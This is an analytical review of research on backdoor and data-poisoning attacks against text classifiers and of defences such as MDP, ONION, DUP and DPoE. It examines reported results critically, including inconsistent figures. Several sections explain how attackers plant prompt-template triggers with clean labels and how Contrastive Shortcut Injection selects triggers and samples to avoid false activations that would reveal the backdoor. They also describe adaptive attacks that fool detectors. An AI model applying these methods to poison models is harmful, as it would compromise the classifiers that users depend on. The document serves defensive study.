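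MDP's perfect score against SOS on SST-2 makes sense because the SOS trigger works only if all three of its words are present. Hiding a fifth of the words removes at least one of them about half the time (1 − 0.8³ = 49%), so the text keeps switching between the two labels, which is the behavior MDP detects best.

The MDP paper claims that MDP missed the fewest triggered inputs for every attack on every dataset, but ONION missed fewer in three of the 25 combinations. All three involved rare-word triggers, which ONION was designed to detect. In one of them, ONION also raised about twice as many false alarms as MDP.

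A larger problem is that ONION's reported error rates and area under the curve (AUC) don't match. For the rare-word trigger on SST-2, ONION missed 9.28% of triggered texts with 2.78% false alarms. The AUC is the probability that a triggered text gets a more suspicious score than a clean one. Those two error rates imply an AUC of at least (1 − 0.0278) × (1 − 0.0928), or 0.88, but the reported value is 0.64. Perhaps the error rates are based on the classifier's answers after ONION has deleted words, while the AUC is based on the perplexity scores alone. Until someone resolves this, the comparison with ONION is less certain than it appears in the table.

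MDP's false alarm rate lay between 4.45% and 5.40% in 22 of the 25 combinations. That is surprisingly steady, because each rate is an average of five draws, and with thresholds set on 32 examples, or 96 for TREC, chance alone should move these averages by one to two points. The researchers may have used more clean data for the threshold than a 16-shot user has. They also searched for the best settings of each defence, which a user can't identify without triggered texts.

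The type of prompt mattered more than any of this. When the researchers replaced the continuous prompts with templates made of words, MDP missed 19.02% of inputs with sentence triggers on SST-2, up from 3.53%. Across the 24 combinations with a clearly reported figure, its miss rate averaged 22%, compared with 5% for the same combinations with continuous prompts. ONION had averaged 26% on the same combinations. MDP therefore loses most of its lead over ONION with the kind of template that Schick and Schütze introduced and ProAttack exploits. The researchers suggest that continuous prompts give more freedom to make clean examples insensitive to masking.

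The anchors contribute a lot to detection. With continuous prompts, a simpler detector that measured only how much masking changed the probability of the predicted class missed 58.37% of inputs with sentence triggers on SST-2. Misses also fell steadily as the number of clean examples per class rose from 4 to 64.

### What a user could expect

When attacks are rare, a 5% false alarm rate can mean that most flagged inputs are harmless. Against a sentence-trigger attack on SST-2, MDP misses 3.53% of triggered inputs and falsely flags 4.45% of clean ones. At those rates, if 100 of 100,000 incoming reviews contained the trigger, MDP would catch 96 of them but also flag about 4,450 clean ones, so about 98% of the flagged reviews would be harmless. MDP also needs 50 extra runs of the model for each review, while RAP needs one.

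The defence assumes that the attacker supplied the model and that the user's few examples are clean. The second assumption fails if the attacker supplies poisoned training data. If eight of a user's 32 examples carry the trigger, as in some of the ProAttack experiments, a quarter of the anchors do too, and the threshold is set partly from poisoned texts. All five tested attacks trained the model to give the target label to triggered texts whatever their content, so the results are little evidence of how well the defence works against clean-label backdoors.

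A template trigger would be hard for MDP to detect for another reason. MDP masks words in the input before adding the template, so it never hides a trigger in the operator's own template. If the trigger template is part of the input, masking typically hides two words out of ten. Parts of ProAttack's template can also activate the backdoor, so many masked copies might keep the target label and look stable. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that masking one word removes the whole trigger.

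### Looking inside the model

More recent detectors examine a model's internal vectors as well as its output. *DUP*, a paper by Hu, Ding and colleagues for the 2026 AAAI conference, combines such a detector with a method for removing the backdoor. Its co-authors include Zhao Shuai, the first author of the ProAttack paper. The setting is again a user who downloads a model from an untrusted supplier and has some clean examples.

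The detector first finds the three layers in which clean examples of different classes are easiest to tell apart. In each one it computes the mean *c* of the clean examples' vectors and their covariance Σ, which describes how the vectors normally vary. The score for a new text with vector *f* is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

$$M = \sqrt{(f - c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (f - c)}$$

For a single number rather than a vector, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If clean texts average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a text at 16 has a distance of 3. A second score measures how the vector changes from layer to layer, and is high when nearly all the changes point in one direction. The detector standardises the two scores and combines them, with 90% of the weight on the distance. It sets its threshold to flag 5% of clean texts.

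Hu and colleagues tested the detector on BERT, BART and two newer models with 3 billion parameters each, LLaMA 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Across three datasets and four attacks, it missed an average of 6.34% of triggered texts, compared with 32.54% for the next best method. An older detector from *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), which also uses distances between internal vectors, missed 48.41%.

STRIP missed 85.29% of triggered inputs and had an average AUC of 52.91%, compared with 50% for guessing. These tests were not limited to 16 examples per class, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain why STRIP did so badly in the MDP tests. ONION also did worse here than in the MDP tests. On SST-2 with BERT, the AddSent attack still succeeded 93.75% of the time after ONION cleaned the texts.

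The new detector missed more triggered texts when the trigger contained no odd words, at least in BERT. On SST-2 it missed 32.13% of texts whose trigger was a writing style and 43.97% of those whose trigger was a sentence structure. ProAttack's trigger, a prompt template, is closer to these than to a rare word, but Hu and colleagues did not test that attack.

The backdoor is removed by training a small low-rank correction (LoRA) on a copy of the model. The training pushes the copy's answers on flagged texts away from the original's and keeps its answers on clean texts correct. It can begin only after triggered texts have reached the detector. On SST-2, this method reduced attack success to between 0% and 5.81% in all 16 combinations of model and attack. BERT lost less than two points of clean accuracy, but Qwen lost between 3 and 12, judging by the starting accuracies in the extended version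 of *DUP* (2025).

Hu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about this kind of defence and trains the model to represent triggered texts much like clean ones. With BERT on SST-2, the attack success rate after the repair rose from 5.81% to 12.28% for the style trigger and stayed below 9% for the other three triggers.

It is unclear how the detector would work for a 16-shot user. The extended version describes 200 clean examples as few, and splits them evenly between estimating normal variation and setting the threshold. A user with 32 examples would have 16 for each. BERT-base's vectors have 768 dimensions, so Σ has almost 300,000 separate entries to estimate from those 16 texts. Hu and colleagues use an estimator designed for small samples, but most of the matrix would still come from its assumptions.

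Researchers still often test new attacks against ONION, and its effectiveness still depends heavily on the trigger. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), one attack on AG's News succeeded between 25.75% and 49.63% of the time after ONION cleaned the texts, depending on the model, while two others succeeded at least 98.25% of the time.

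## From 2023: training defences that treat a backdoor as a shortcut

Detectors of triggered inputs run after training, when the classifier already contains the backdoor. A user who has the training data can try to keep the backdoor out of the model. In 2023, two teams tried this with methods from research on dataset bias. They reasoned that a backdoor is a shortcut somebody planted, so methods that stop a model from learning accidental shortcuts might also work on planted ones. Their methods worked well on large training sets with changed labels. The evidence on clean-label attacks is weaker, and the tests did not include few-shot classifiers.

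### A small model that absorbs the easy cue

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, trained a small model, made of only the first few layers of BERT, together with a main model, the whole of BERT. Earlier work had found that models learn backdoors more easily than the real task, so the small model should learn little besides the trigger, which doesn't have to be known in advance. The main model then gains little from learning what the small one already predicts. After training, the user classifies with the main model alone.

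The method is called denoised product of experts (DPoE). During training, it combines the two models' class probabilities, *p* from the main model and *b* from the small one:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + \beta \log b)$$

With *β* = 1, this multiplies the two probabilities for each class and rescales the products to sum to 1. Training then raises the main model's score for the given label in proportion to 1 − *p̂*, where *p̂* is the combined probability of that label. In both invented examples below, the training label is "positive" and the main model gives it a probability of 0.30.

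| Training example | Small model | Main model | Combined | Push on the main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [trigger] A lousy film. | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| A charming film. | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

For the first example, the products are 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 for "positive" and 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 for "negative", so the combined probability of "positive" is 0.285/0.320, or 0.89, and the push is 0.11. Without the small model, the push would have been 0.70, over six times as strong. With *β* = 2, it would be less than 0.01. The small model assigns both labels equal probability for the second example, so the main model learns from it as usual.

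The wrong labels cause a further problem, because the main model may learn something false from up to a fifth of the training set. Liu and colleagues tried four known remedies for noisy labels. One, R-Drop, runs each example through the model twice with different random units switched off and penalises disagreement between the two outputs. Another gives less weight to examples about which the small model is very confident.

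They also needed a way to choose settings such as *β* without clean data or known triggers. After a training run, they treat an example as probably poisoned if the small model predicts its label with near certainty and the main model assigns that label a low probability. They treat examples with the opposite pattern as probably clean. Good settings give the main model low accuracy on the first group and high accuracy on the second.

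### Results by type of trigger

Liu and colleagues tested the method on SST-2, offensive tweets and AG News, using full training sets. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the three datasets, when the method used R-Drop to deal with wrong labels. The poisoning rate is the share of the whole training set that was poisoned.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | No defence | ONION | RAP | DPoE without denoising | DPoE | Model trained on clean data |
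|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 5% | 99.2 | 17.0 | 30.3 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Sentence | 5% | 99.9 | 71.9 | 64.5 | 11.3 | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| Sentence structure | 20% | 98.1 | 93.4 | 63.8 | 17.2 | 13.1 | 11.9 |
| Mixture of all three | 20% | 98.5 | 60.4 | 56.0 | 14.8 | 9.5 | 9.2 |

The last column gives the rate of ordinary errors on triggered texts, and DPoE brought attack success close to that rate for every kind of trigger. Most of the improvement came from the small model, and denoising added a few points. The best of the four denoising methods for handling wrong labels varied by dataset. Against the sentence-structure trigger on AG News, label smoothing cut attack success to 0.05%, while the other three left it between 11% and 15%. On SST-2, re-weighting did best against the same trigger.

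The paper's claim that the defence no longer lowers clean accuracy is too strong. It holds for the tweets, but on AG News the R-Drop version scored 2.0 to 3.7 points below a model trained on clean data in three of the four tests. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, attack success stayed below 20% in all eight tests, and clean accuracy was 0.5 to 3.5 points lower than without the defence.

### Would it work on clean labels and few examples?

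Liu and colleagues tested neither clean-label attacks nor few-shot classifiers. The formula doesn't depend on wrong labels, and with clean labels the denoising step would have nothing to correct. Choosing the settings is more of a problem, because it relies on the main model giving a poisoned example's label a low probability. But "[trigger] A charming film" really is a favourable review, so a good main model would give its label a high probability, and the search for likely poisoned examples would miss it.

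Few-shot training raises another difficulty. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier debiasing method by Utama and co-authors that trains a model on less than 1% of the training data so that it learns the shortcuts and little else. A 16-shot classifier also sees very little data, so a main model trained on 32 examples is unlikely to learn anything deeper than the small model beside it. The defence could also waste data. If half of the positive reviews carry the trigger and the small model predicts their labels, the main model has only eight other positive reviews to learn from.

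### A benchmark with both kinds of poisoning

*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, by Ashim Gupta and Amrith Krishna, compares defences under both kinds of poisoning. Gupta and Krishna always used a rare token as the trigger and altered enough examples for the attack to succeed more than 99.5% of the time on an undefended BERT classifier. The table shows their SST-2 results as clean accuracy followed by attack success, in per cent.

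| Defence | Changed labels | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 / 100 | 95.3 / 100 |
| ONION | 59.5 / 28.3 | 56.2 / 29.3 |
| Replacing half the words at random | 82.8 / 55.5 | 82.2 / 55.4 |
| Translating test texts to French and back | 86.5 / 42.0 | 85.8 / 42.2 |
| Translating training and test texts | 89.9 / 35.3 | 87.4 / 35.2 |
| Label of the 10 most similar training texts | 88.7 / 21.3 | 89.8 / 22.4 |
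| Vote of 100 models | 87.8 / 16.8 | 86.9 / 16.6 |
| One model trained on the 100 models' answers | 88.3 / 13.6 | 87.7 / 13.3 |

The last two defences split the training set into 100 parts and train a classifier on each. In the first, the 100 classifiers vote on every new text. In the second, which Gupta and Krishna introduced, the classifiers' combined predictions replace the training labels, and a single new classifier learns from them. The second defence gave the lowest attack success rate. The clean-label attack still succeeded 13.3% of the time, which is about what ordinary mistakes would produce, since the defended classifier also mislabelled 12.3% of clean reviews. But the undefended classifier mislabelled only 4.7%.

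The results hardly differ between the two columns, nor did they for a stronger clean-label attack that Gupta and Krishna designed. This is odd for the voting method, which is usually justified on the grounds that a few poisoned examples can affect only a few of the parts, so the clean majority outvotes them. But the plain clean-label attack needed almost 3,000 altered examples, which puts about 30 into each part of roughly 600, so hardly any part would be clean. A likelier explanation is that 30 examples were too few for a model to learn the trigger. With 10 parts instead of 100, each part had about 300 altered examples, and the attack succeeded 88.3% of the time.

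A few-shot user can't split the data this way. Splitting a 32-example set into four parts would leave eight examples in each, and if the attacker had altered eight of the 32, each part would contain two examples with the trigger on average.

ONION's accuracy here was barely above guessing, although it kept about 88% on SST-2 in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Gupta and Krishna point out that ONION's original tests used triggers of several words, which fail if any one word is deleted. That could explain a difference in attack success but not the loss of accuracy on clean texts, so their ONION results are probably due more to its settings than to the method. Comparing new texts with similar training texts worked for sentiment but failed on MNLI, where accuracy fell to about 46%.

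### Counting words against labels

A defender can also look for the shortcut in the data before training anything. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, used a statistic that Gardner and colleagues had applied to natural biases. For a word that occurs in *n* training examples, it compares the share of those examples with a given label, *p̂*, with the share *p* that the label has in the whole dataset:

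$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}$$

Suppose half of all examples are positive. A word that occurs in 100 examples, 60 of them positive, scores 0.10/0.05 = 2. If all 100 were positive, it would score 10. He and colleagues scored words and grammatical structures as possible cues, then removed every example containing one with an extreme score.

The experiments used training sets in which 20% of the examples were poisoned and had their labels changed. On SST-2, filtering reduced attack success from 100% to 9.0% for rare words and 3.4% for an inserted sentence, practically the same as for a clean model. Filtering was less reliable against the sentence-structure trigger. On AG News, about 7% of the poisoned examples passed the filter, and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. The filter also removed 3.5% to 37.6% of the clean examples, which is a bigger problem with 32 reviews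 than with 108,000 news articles.

Yan, Gupta and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, had already tried a similar count on clean-label attacks. They kept every training example but deleted all words that scored above 3. With 5% of SST-2 poisoned, this lowered attack success from 49.9% to 33.9% for a sentence-structure trigger, from 31.5% to 27.9% for a writing-style trigger, and from 66.2% to 56.7% for their own attack. Clean accuracy fell by about one point. None of the five existing defences they tried lowered any of these attack success rates by more than six points.

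One of those five was RAP, which lowered the success rate of the sentence-structure attack by only two points. In tests by Liu and colleagues, RAP had lowered it by 45 points against the same kind of trigger on SST-2 with changed labels. Their attack was also stronger and poisoned four times as much of the data, so labels may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap fits the earlier suspicion that RAP works less well on clean-label backdoors. Gupta and Krishna's more encouraging results come from tests that used a rare token as the trigger and attacks strengthened until they almost always worked.

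*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) also gives clean-label results. It reports that many existing defences failed against attacks that altered 1% of the training data, and that its own method, which uses "antidote" data, did better without a noticeable loss of accuracy. That result used 0.8 antidote examples for each poisoned one, so a defender would have to guess how many to use.

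### The word-frequency defence for fine-tuning data

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, applied word counts to a set-up closer to prompt-based fine-tuning. Each review came with a question about its sentiment, and the model, FLAN-T5-small, answered in words. The defender first removes very common words such as "and" and "are", then scores each remaining word *w* by

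$$\text{LLR}(w) = \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{target class})}{P(w \mid \text{other classes})}$$

where each *P* is the word's share of all the words in those texts. Honest words of praise score highly too, so there is a second step. The defender adds each of the top-scoring words to the other class's training texts and counts how many answers change. Since the target label is unknown, the defender repeats the procedure for each class.

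In the main clean-label test, Raghuram and colleagues added a one-word trigger to 5% of SST-2's positive reviews, or about 2.6% of the training set. The trigger then occurred 185 times in positive reviews and 11 times in negative ones, and it had the highest score of any word. Adding it to negative reviews changed the model's prediction to positive for 90.91% of them. "Powerful" had the second-highest score. It occurred 36 times in positive reviews and never in negative ones, and adding it changed the prediction for 54.19% of negative reviews. The gap is clear, but an ordinary word can also have a large effect on this small model.

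The defence was weaker against attacks that changed labels. With about 17 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, but the trigger ranked only 639th, so the defender would have to test hundreds of words. An attacker who spreads the poisoning over several synonyms would also lower each word's score. The tests used only single-word triggers and film reviews.

Raghuram and colleagues also tried to weaken a backdoor by training the model further on clean reviews. After 20,000 restaurant reviews, attack success on IMDB film reviews fell from 72.94% to 13.16%. On SST-2, where the model had learned the backdoor, it fell only from 99.23% to 86.40%, and was still 52.85% after 100,000 clean reviews. Adding clean data may therefore work slowly even when there is plenty of it.

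### A table of templates against labels

Word counts may miss a template used as a trigger. If the defender discards common words first, some of the template's words disappear, and words it shares with the other template don't help identify the trigger. Treating each template as a single cue and counting its labels is simpler. In the earlier 32-example illustration of ProAttack, template B appeared with eight positive reviews and no negative ones. When a template occurs with only one of two equally common labels, its *z*-score is the square root of the number of examples containing it, here √8, or 2.83, so a threshold of 3, like the one in *BITE*, would not have flagged it.

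With so few examples, it is better to calculate directly how often an unpoisoned set would be this lopsided by chance. The next table gives these chances for 16 positive and 16 negative examples, with template B assigned at random. It includes both all-positive and all-negative results because the defender doesn't know the target label, so the chances are twice the earlier ones, which covered only all-positive results.

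| Examples with template B, all in one class | *z*-score | Innocent sets that look the same |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 48% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 10% |
| 6 | 2.45 | 1.8% |
| 8 | 2.83 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.02% |

Eight out of eight is unlikely to happen by chance. Four out of four happens in one innocent set in ten, yet four altered examples were enough to give ProAttack a 41% success rate on SST-2 with BERT-large. A defender who also flags near misses, such as seven out of eight, will get more false alarms, because about 3.7% of innocent sets are at least that lopsided.

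The check gets weaker as the number of templates grows. With four templates on eight examples each, about 1% of unpoisoned sets contain at least one template that occurs with a single label. With 16 templates on two examples each, about eight templates will occur with a single label by chance, which makes the table useless. A lopsided count can also arise without an attack if a dataset's makers combined several sources, each with its own template and mix of labels.

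### Assigning templates at random

The simplest remedy is for the user to assign the templates rather than rely on the data supplier's assignment. If the user replaces the supplied templates with a single one for all 32 texts, the classifier has no difference in template wording to learn. A user who wants to keep several wordings, perhaps so that the classifier copes with different phrasings, can assign them at random.

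In such a small set, assigning templates purely at random can still leave them correlated with the labels. If the user puts 16 randomly chosen examples into template B and the rest into template A, at least 11 of the 16 will share a label in about one case in 13. A classifier that used only the template could then get at least 22 of the 32 examples right. Randomising within each class avoids this by putting eight positive and eight negative reviews in each template. The template alone then predicts the label no better than chance, whereas in the ProAttack illustration it predicted 75% of the labels.

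The user could also put every text into both templates, which gives 64 training examples. Each negative review then appears in template B with its correct label, which makes it a counterexample to the planted rule. Counterexamples helped only partly in the GPT-3 tests by Si and colleagues.

Both the audit and the random assignment are untested inferences. The word-count experiments support the general idea of looking for cues that go with one label, but they used far larger training sets and mostly changed labels. Balancing the templates also does not guarantee that a classifier will ignore them, since some combination of template and text could still match the labels by chance.

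Both measures also require the user to see or control the templates. This is easy for someone who formats the texts or writes the examples into a chat model's prompt, but harder with a public dataset whose texts are already in templates. Neither measure affects a trigger inside the review itself.

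## 2024: the hypothesis that contrast creates the shortcut

Liu and colleagues defended against backdoors by treating them as planted shortcuts, and Xie and colleagues used the same idea to build an attack. They proposed that a model learns a planted cue from correctly labeled examples only if the cue points to the target label much more strongly than the rest of the text does. Their attack, built on this hypothesis, needs far fewer altered examples than ProAttack to gain the same control over a classifier. But most of the evidence for this comes from large training sets, and the few-shot results changed between the two versions of the paper in a way that affects how well they support the hypothesis.

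### Prompts that resemble the trigger

ProAttack's trigger is an ordinary prompt template, so it is hard to spot in the training data, but honest users also write similar prompts. Xie and colleagues planted the backdoor in BERT-base using SST-2, then tested the trigger and four similar prompts. Three were parts of the trigger, and the fourth asked for the same judgement in different words. The table shows the percentage of negative reviews that each prompt caused the model to classify as positive.

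| Wording placed before the review | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 11.20 | 99.78 |
| First part of the trigger | 10.76 | 93.86 |
| Second part of the trigger | 11.03 | 99.01 |
| Third part of the trigger | 6.36 | 77.52 |
| Reworded request | 10.77 | 96.60 |

The clean model's figures are about what ordinary mistakes would produce, so the wordings themselves are harmless. On ordinary inputs, the backdoored model's accuracy was 91.68% and the clean model's was 91.61%, so a test with only the usual template would have missed the backdoor.

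Yang and colleagues had investigated the cause in 2021, using a backdoor triggered by a whole sentence. In the last layer of their backdoored BERT, the position used for classification drew most of its information from the trigger's words and almost none from the rest of the review. Even part of the trigger sentence on its own attracted much of that attention. The model had apparently learned to add up evidence from the individual words, and a few of them were enough to activate the backdoor.

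Accidental activation is a nuisance for users, but it gives the operator an easy way to find the backdoor without knowing the trigger. Suppose an operator tests several common phrasings of the task on 16 negative reviews held out of training. If one phrasing is as close to the trigger as the first part in the table, the model would label about 15 of the 16 reviews positive. An attacker therefore has a strong reason to make the trigger more exact.

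### Training on near-copies

The usual remedy is negative augmentation, which Yang and colleagues introduced for attacks that change labels. The attacker adds near-copies of the trigger to texts of every class and leaves their labels correct. As a result, the near-copies do not predict the label, and only the complete trigger is associated with one class. Yang and colleagues note that the near-copies have to appear in the target class too, or they would become triggers for a new backdoor.

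Xie and colleagues applied this to ProAttack on the full SST-2 training set. At poisoning rates up to 5% of the target class, it stopped most accidental activation, keeping the average false trigger rate below 15%. But the attack became much weaker once the poisoning rate dropped below about 6%. At 0.5%, 1% and 2%, little of the backdoor remained. The attack succeeded only about 20% of the time, and the clean model in the table above already mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews that carried the trigger.

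Xie and colleagues blame the correct labels in clean-label training sets. In a dirty-label attack, a negative review with the complete trigger is labeled "positive", while a negative review with a near-copy is labeled "negative". To fit both, a model must learn to distinguish the complete trigger from the near-copy. A clean-label training set contains no such pair, so a model can fit every example using the review alone, without the prompt.

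ProAttack avoids this problem in ordinary use because its trigger is easy to learn. Negative augmentation makes the trigger harder to learn, since the model has to detect a particular combination of words instead of any few of the trigger's words. The words of the review may then be easier to learn than the trigger.

### What contrast means

This led Xie and colleagues to ask whether a trigger is easy to learn only in comparison with the text around it. They had two quantities to work with, the trigger and the choice of texts that carry it. Their objective is to make the target label's probability rise as much as possible when the trigger is added. In simplified notation, it is

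$$\max_{\tau,\,x}\; \big[\, p(y_t \mid x \oplus \tau) - p(y_t \mid x) \,\big]$$

Here *x* is a text from the target class, *τ* is the trigger, *x* ⊕ *τ* is the text with the trigger added, and *y_t* is the target label. Suppose a trigger multiplies the odds of "positive" by nine. If the model gives a lukewarm review a 50% probability of being positive, the trigger raises it to 90%, an increase of 0.40. For an enthusiastic review, the probability rises from 95% to 99.4%, an increase of only 0.044. The trigger's contrast is therefore about nine times as large with the lukewarm review.

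The way classifiers learn gives a reason to expect this to matter. Most are trained with cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct label. The derivative of this loss with respect to the correct label's logit is *p* − 1, so training pulls that logit up with strength 1 − *p*, as in the DPoE example. The pull is 0.05 if the model already gives the target label a probability of 0.95, but 0.70, or 14 times as strong, if it gives 0.30.

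This pull acts on everything in the input that affects the logit. A word of praise may occur in only one or two of the altered reviews, but the trigger occurs in all of them. On the first pass, the pulls on the trigger add up to about 7 with ten altered reviews at 0.30, compared with 0.5 with ten at 0.95. These figures are illustrative. The pulls shrink as the model learns, and Xie and colleagues didn't measure them.

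The same arithmetic raises a difficulty for the other half of the hypothesis, the strength of the trigger. The pull in training depends on the probability of the target label with the trigger already in place. If a review starts at 0.30 and the trigger multiplies the odds by ten, the probability rises to 0.81 and the pull drops from 0.70 to 0.19. A trigger that already points to the target label therefore weakens the pull on the model to learn about that trigger.

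But such a trigger also needs less learning. To turn a negative review that the model considers 5% likely to be positive, the trigger has to multiply the odds by 19. A neutral trigger must get that whole factor from training, while one that starts with a factor of ten needs only a further 1.9. The word "contrast" thus covers two effects, and an experiment that confirms one doesn't confirm the other. The first is that the model learns more about the trigger when the texts are weakly indicative. The second is that the model has less to learn when the trigger itself is strongly indicative.

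### Contrastive Shortcut Injection

Xie and colleagues used the hypothesis to design an attack called Contrastive Shortcut Injection (CSI). CSI selects a trigger and a set of training samples, one for each side of the contrast. The trigger is a natural-sounding prompt that already tilts a model towards the target label, and the samples are the target-class texts that a clean model scores as least typical of that class. CSI also uses negative augmentation so that near-copies of the trigger don't set off the backdoor.

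In the main comparison, Xie and colleagues used full training sets and a poisoning rate of 10%. The models were BERT-base and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. Each table cell gives attack success and then the average false trigger rate, in per cent.

| Dataset and model | Clean model | ProAttack | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | 9.87 / 10.09 | 99.78 / 75.99 | 100 / 7.60 |
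| SST-2, DistilBERT | 9.98 / 10.97 | 96.60 / 66.23 | 100 / 10.67 |
| IMDB, BERT | 8.52 / 8.89 | 99.33 / 92.95 | 100 / 9.27 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 9.87 / 9.64 | 100 / 97.53 | 100 / 8.82 |
| OLID, BERT | 22.13 / 19.66 | 100 / 90.73 | 100 / 16.70 |
| OLID, DistilBERT | 23.19 / 20.41 | 100 / 93.31 | 100 / 10.33 |

ProAttack already succeeded nearly every time at this rate, so CSI's gain is in reducing the errors caused by look-alike prompts. With CSI, these prompts caused fewer errors than in a clean model in five of the six cases, and slightly more in the sixth, BERT on IMDB (9.27% against 8.89%). An operator who tried common phrasings on 16 negative reviews would now see one or two mistakes instead of 15. Clean accuracy was within half a point of the clean model's in five cases and 1.4 points lower in the sixth, DistilBERT on IMDB.

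Xie and colleagues also interpret CSI's accuracy as a sign of a stronger shortcut, because it lies between that of ProAttack and that of two dirty-label attacks, which they expect to reduce accuracy more. The differences are too small to support this interpretation. On SST-2, averaged over the two models, ProAttack scored 91.35% and CSI 91.17%, a difference of about three reviews in a test set of 1,821.

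The results at low poisoning rates are more impressive. On SST-2, CSI succeeded 85% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%. At 0.5%, it succeeded 74% of the time, with a false trigger rate below 10%. ProAttack with negative augmentation succeeded about 20% of the time at both rates. About half of the 6,920 training reviews are positive, so 1% of the target class is roughly 35 reviews and 0.5% is about 17.

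Poisoning rates this low are impossible with 16 examples per class, so the claim that CSI works with very little poisoned data applies to users who train on thousands of texts. For someone with 32 examples, the relevant evidence is the ablation, in which Xie and colleagues switched the parts of the attack on and off.

### Which part of the attack does the work

The ablation starts from ProAttack and adds the parts in different combinations. Each cell again gives attack success followed by the false trigger rate.

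| Attack | Full training set | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ProAttack | 97.81 / 80.37 | 96.96 / 91.22 |
| With negative augmentation | 30.66 / 23.47 | 40.41 / 17.18 |
| With negative augmentation and sample choice | 77.33 / 22.51 | 53.33 / 22.32 |
| With negative augmentation and trigger choice | 100 / 19.19 | 99.47 / 14.23 |
| With all three (CSI) | 100 / 13.88 | 92.01 / 11.95 |

With the full training set, sample choice more than doubled the success rate, from 30.66% to 77.33%, and hardly changed the false trigger rate. This is the paper's best evidence for the contrast hypothesis, because the trigger stayed the same and only the texts that carried it changed. The result also fits the cross-entropy illustration, in which less typical texts leave more loss for the trigger to reduce.

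In the few-shot case, with a few dozen training examples, the choice of trigger prompt accounted for nearly all of the improvement. It raised the success rate from 40.41% to 99.47%, and choosing the samples as well lowered it to 92.01%. Sample choice alone added only 13 points, and false triggers rose by five points.

Xie and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of data, which makes it hard to find texts that contribute little to the target label. Sample selection may also work poorly because it relies on a clean model's predictions for each text. When that model has been trained on only 32 texts, its predictions are a poor guide, particularly for those same texts. If the attacker also needs to alter half of the class, as ProAttack did to become reliable on SST-2 with BERT-large, there is little room for selection because only the other half can be left out.

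Their explanation for trigger choice is that few-shot classifiers are very sensitive to prompts, so a slanted prompt can draw on what the model learned before fine-tuning. This is plausible, since Gao and colleagues showed how much the choice of label words matters with 32 examples. But the explanation relies on the model's existing biases, not on a shortcut created by contrast in the training data. The few-shot results would look much the same if contrast played no part in training.

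Sample choice also stretches the meaning of "clean label". The example of an altered text in the paper's appendix is a review labeled "positive" that warns the film is for serious film buffs only. The label is original, but a careful reader might dispute it. The texts that a model rates least typical of a class will include some that annotators mislabeled. Part of the benefit may therefore come from texts that act like dirty-label examples, and a defender who rechecks the most doubtful labels would look at those texts first. Later work, including *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), tested sample choice separately.

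### Numbers that don't agree

Several figures in the paper conflict with one another, most seriously in the ablation. An earlier preprint contains the same ablation table, with the same accuracies and false trigger rates to two decimal places, but different attack success rates in the last two rows.

| Attack success | Preprint | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Full training set, trigger choice | 55.78 | 100 |
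| Full training set, all three parts | 100 | 100 |
| Few-shot, trigger choice | 85.47 | 99.47 |
| Few-shot, all three parts | 100 | 92.01 |

Adding sample choice to the few-shot attack raised success by about 15 points in the preprint but lowered it by about seven in the published version. With full data, sample choice added 44 points on top of trigger choice in the preprint and none in the published version. The accuracies are the same in both versions, though retraining the models would normally have changed them, so the new success figures probably come from a correction or a new measurement of success alone. Until the reason is known, the table can't show whether sample choice adds anything once the attacker has a good trigger.

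It is also uncertain which components the trigger-choice row tests. The preprint's tick marks show trigger choice and sample choice without negative augmentation, but its discussion describes the row as the test of trigger choice, and the low false trigger rates would be surprising without negative augmentation. The reading in the table above therefore seems more likely. If the tick marks are right, no row tests trigger choice without sample choice.

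It isn't clear which dataset the ablation used. The caption names SST-2, but the accuracies with the full training set run from 75.49% to 79.33%. In the main comparison, BERT-base scored about 91.5% on SST-2 and about 80% on OLID, so the numbers look like OLID's. The dataset matters because the clean BERT model sent 9.87% of triggered inputs to the target label on SST-2 but 22.13% on OLID. If the ablation used OLID, the 30.66% success rate for ProAttack with negative augmentation is only about nine points above the clean model's rate.

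Whichever dataset it was, the few-shot accuracies are strangely high. In three of the five rows, the few-shot classifier was more accurate than the one trained on thousands of examples. A lucky draw of training texts could explain this, but the table contains no standard deviations or repeated draws. The seven-point difference between trigger choice alone and the complete attack could also be luck.

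The ablation table doesn't give a poisoning rate. If the rate was 10%, as in the main comparison, the attacker altered one or two of 16 target-class examples, or about two of 24 on OLID. When Zhao and colleagues tested ProAttack on BERT-large with two altered examples, its success rate was 12.83% on SST-2 and 57.74% on OLID. Xie and colleagues' 96.96% success rate for the same attack suggests that they altered considerably more examples.

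The remaining discrepancies matter less:

- The introduction claims 96% success at a poisoning rate of 1%, while the results section gives 85% for SST-2. Both are far above ProAttack's 20% or so with negative augmentation.
- ProAttack's false trigger rate on SST-2 with BERT is 75.99% in the main comparison. The three look-alike prompts that the published paper tests separately average 91.04%, and the preprint's highest three average 96.49%. The lower figure makes CSI's advantage look smaller than it may be.
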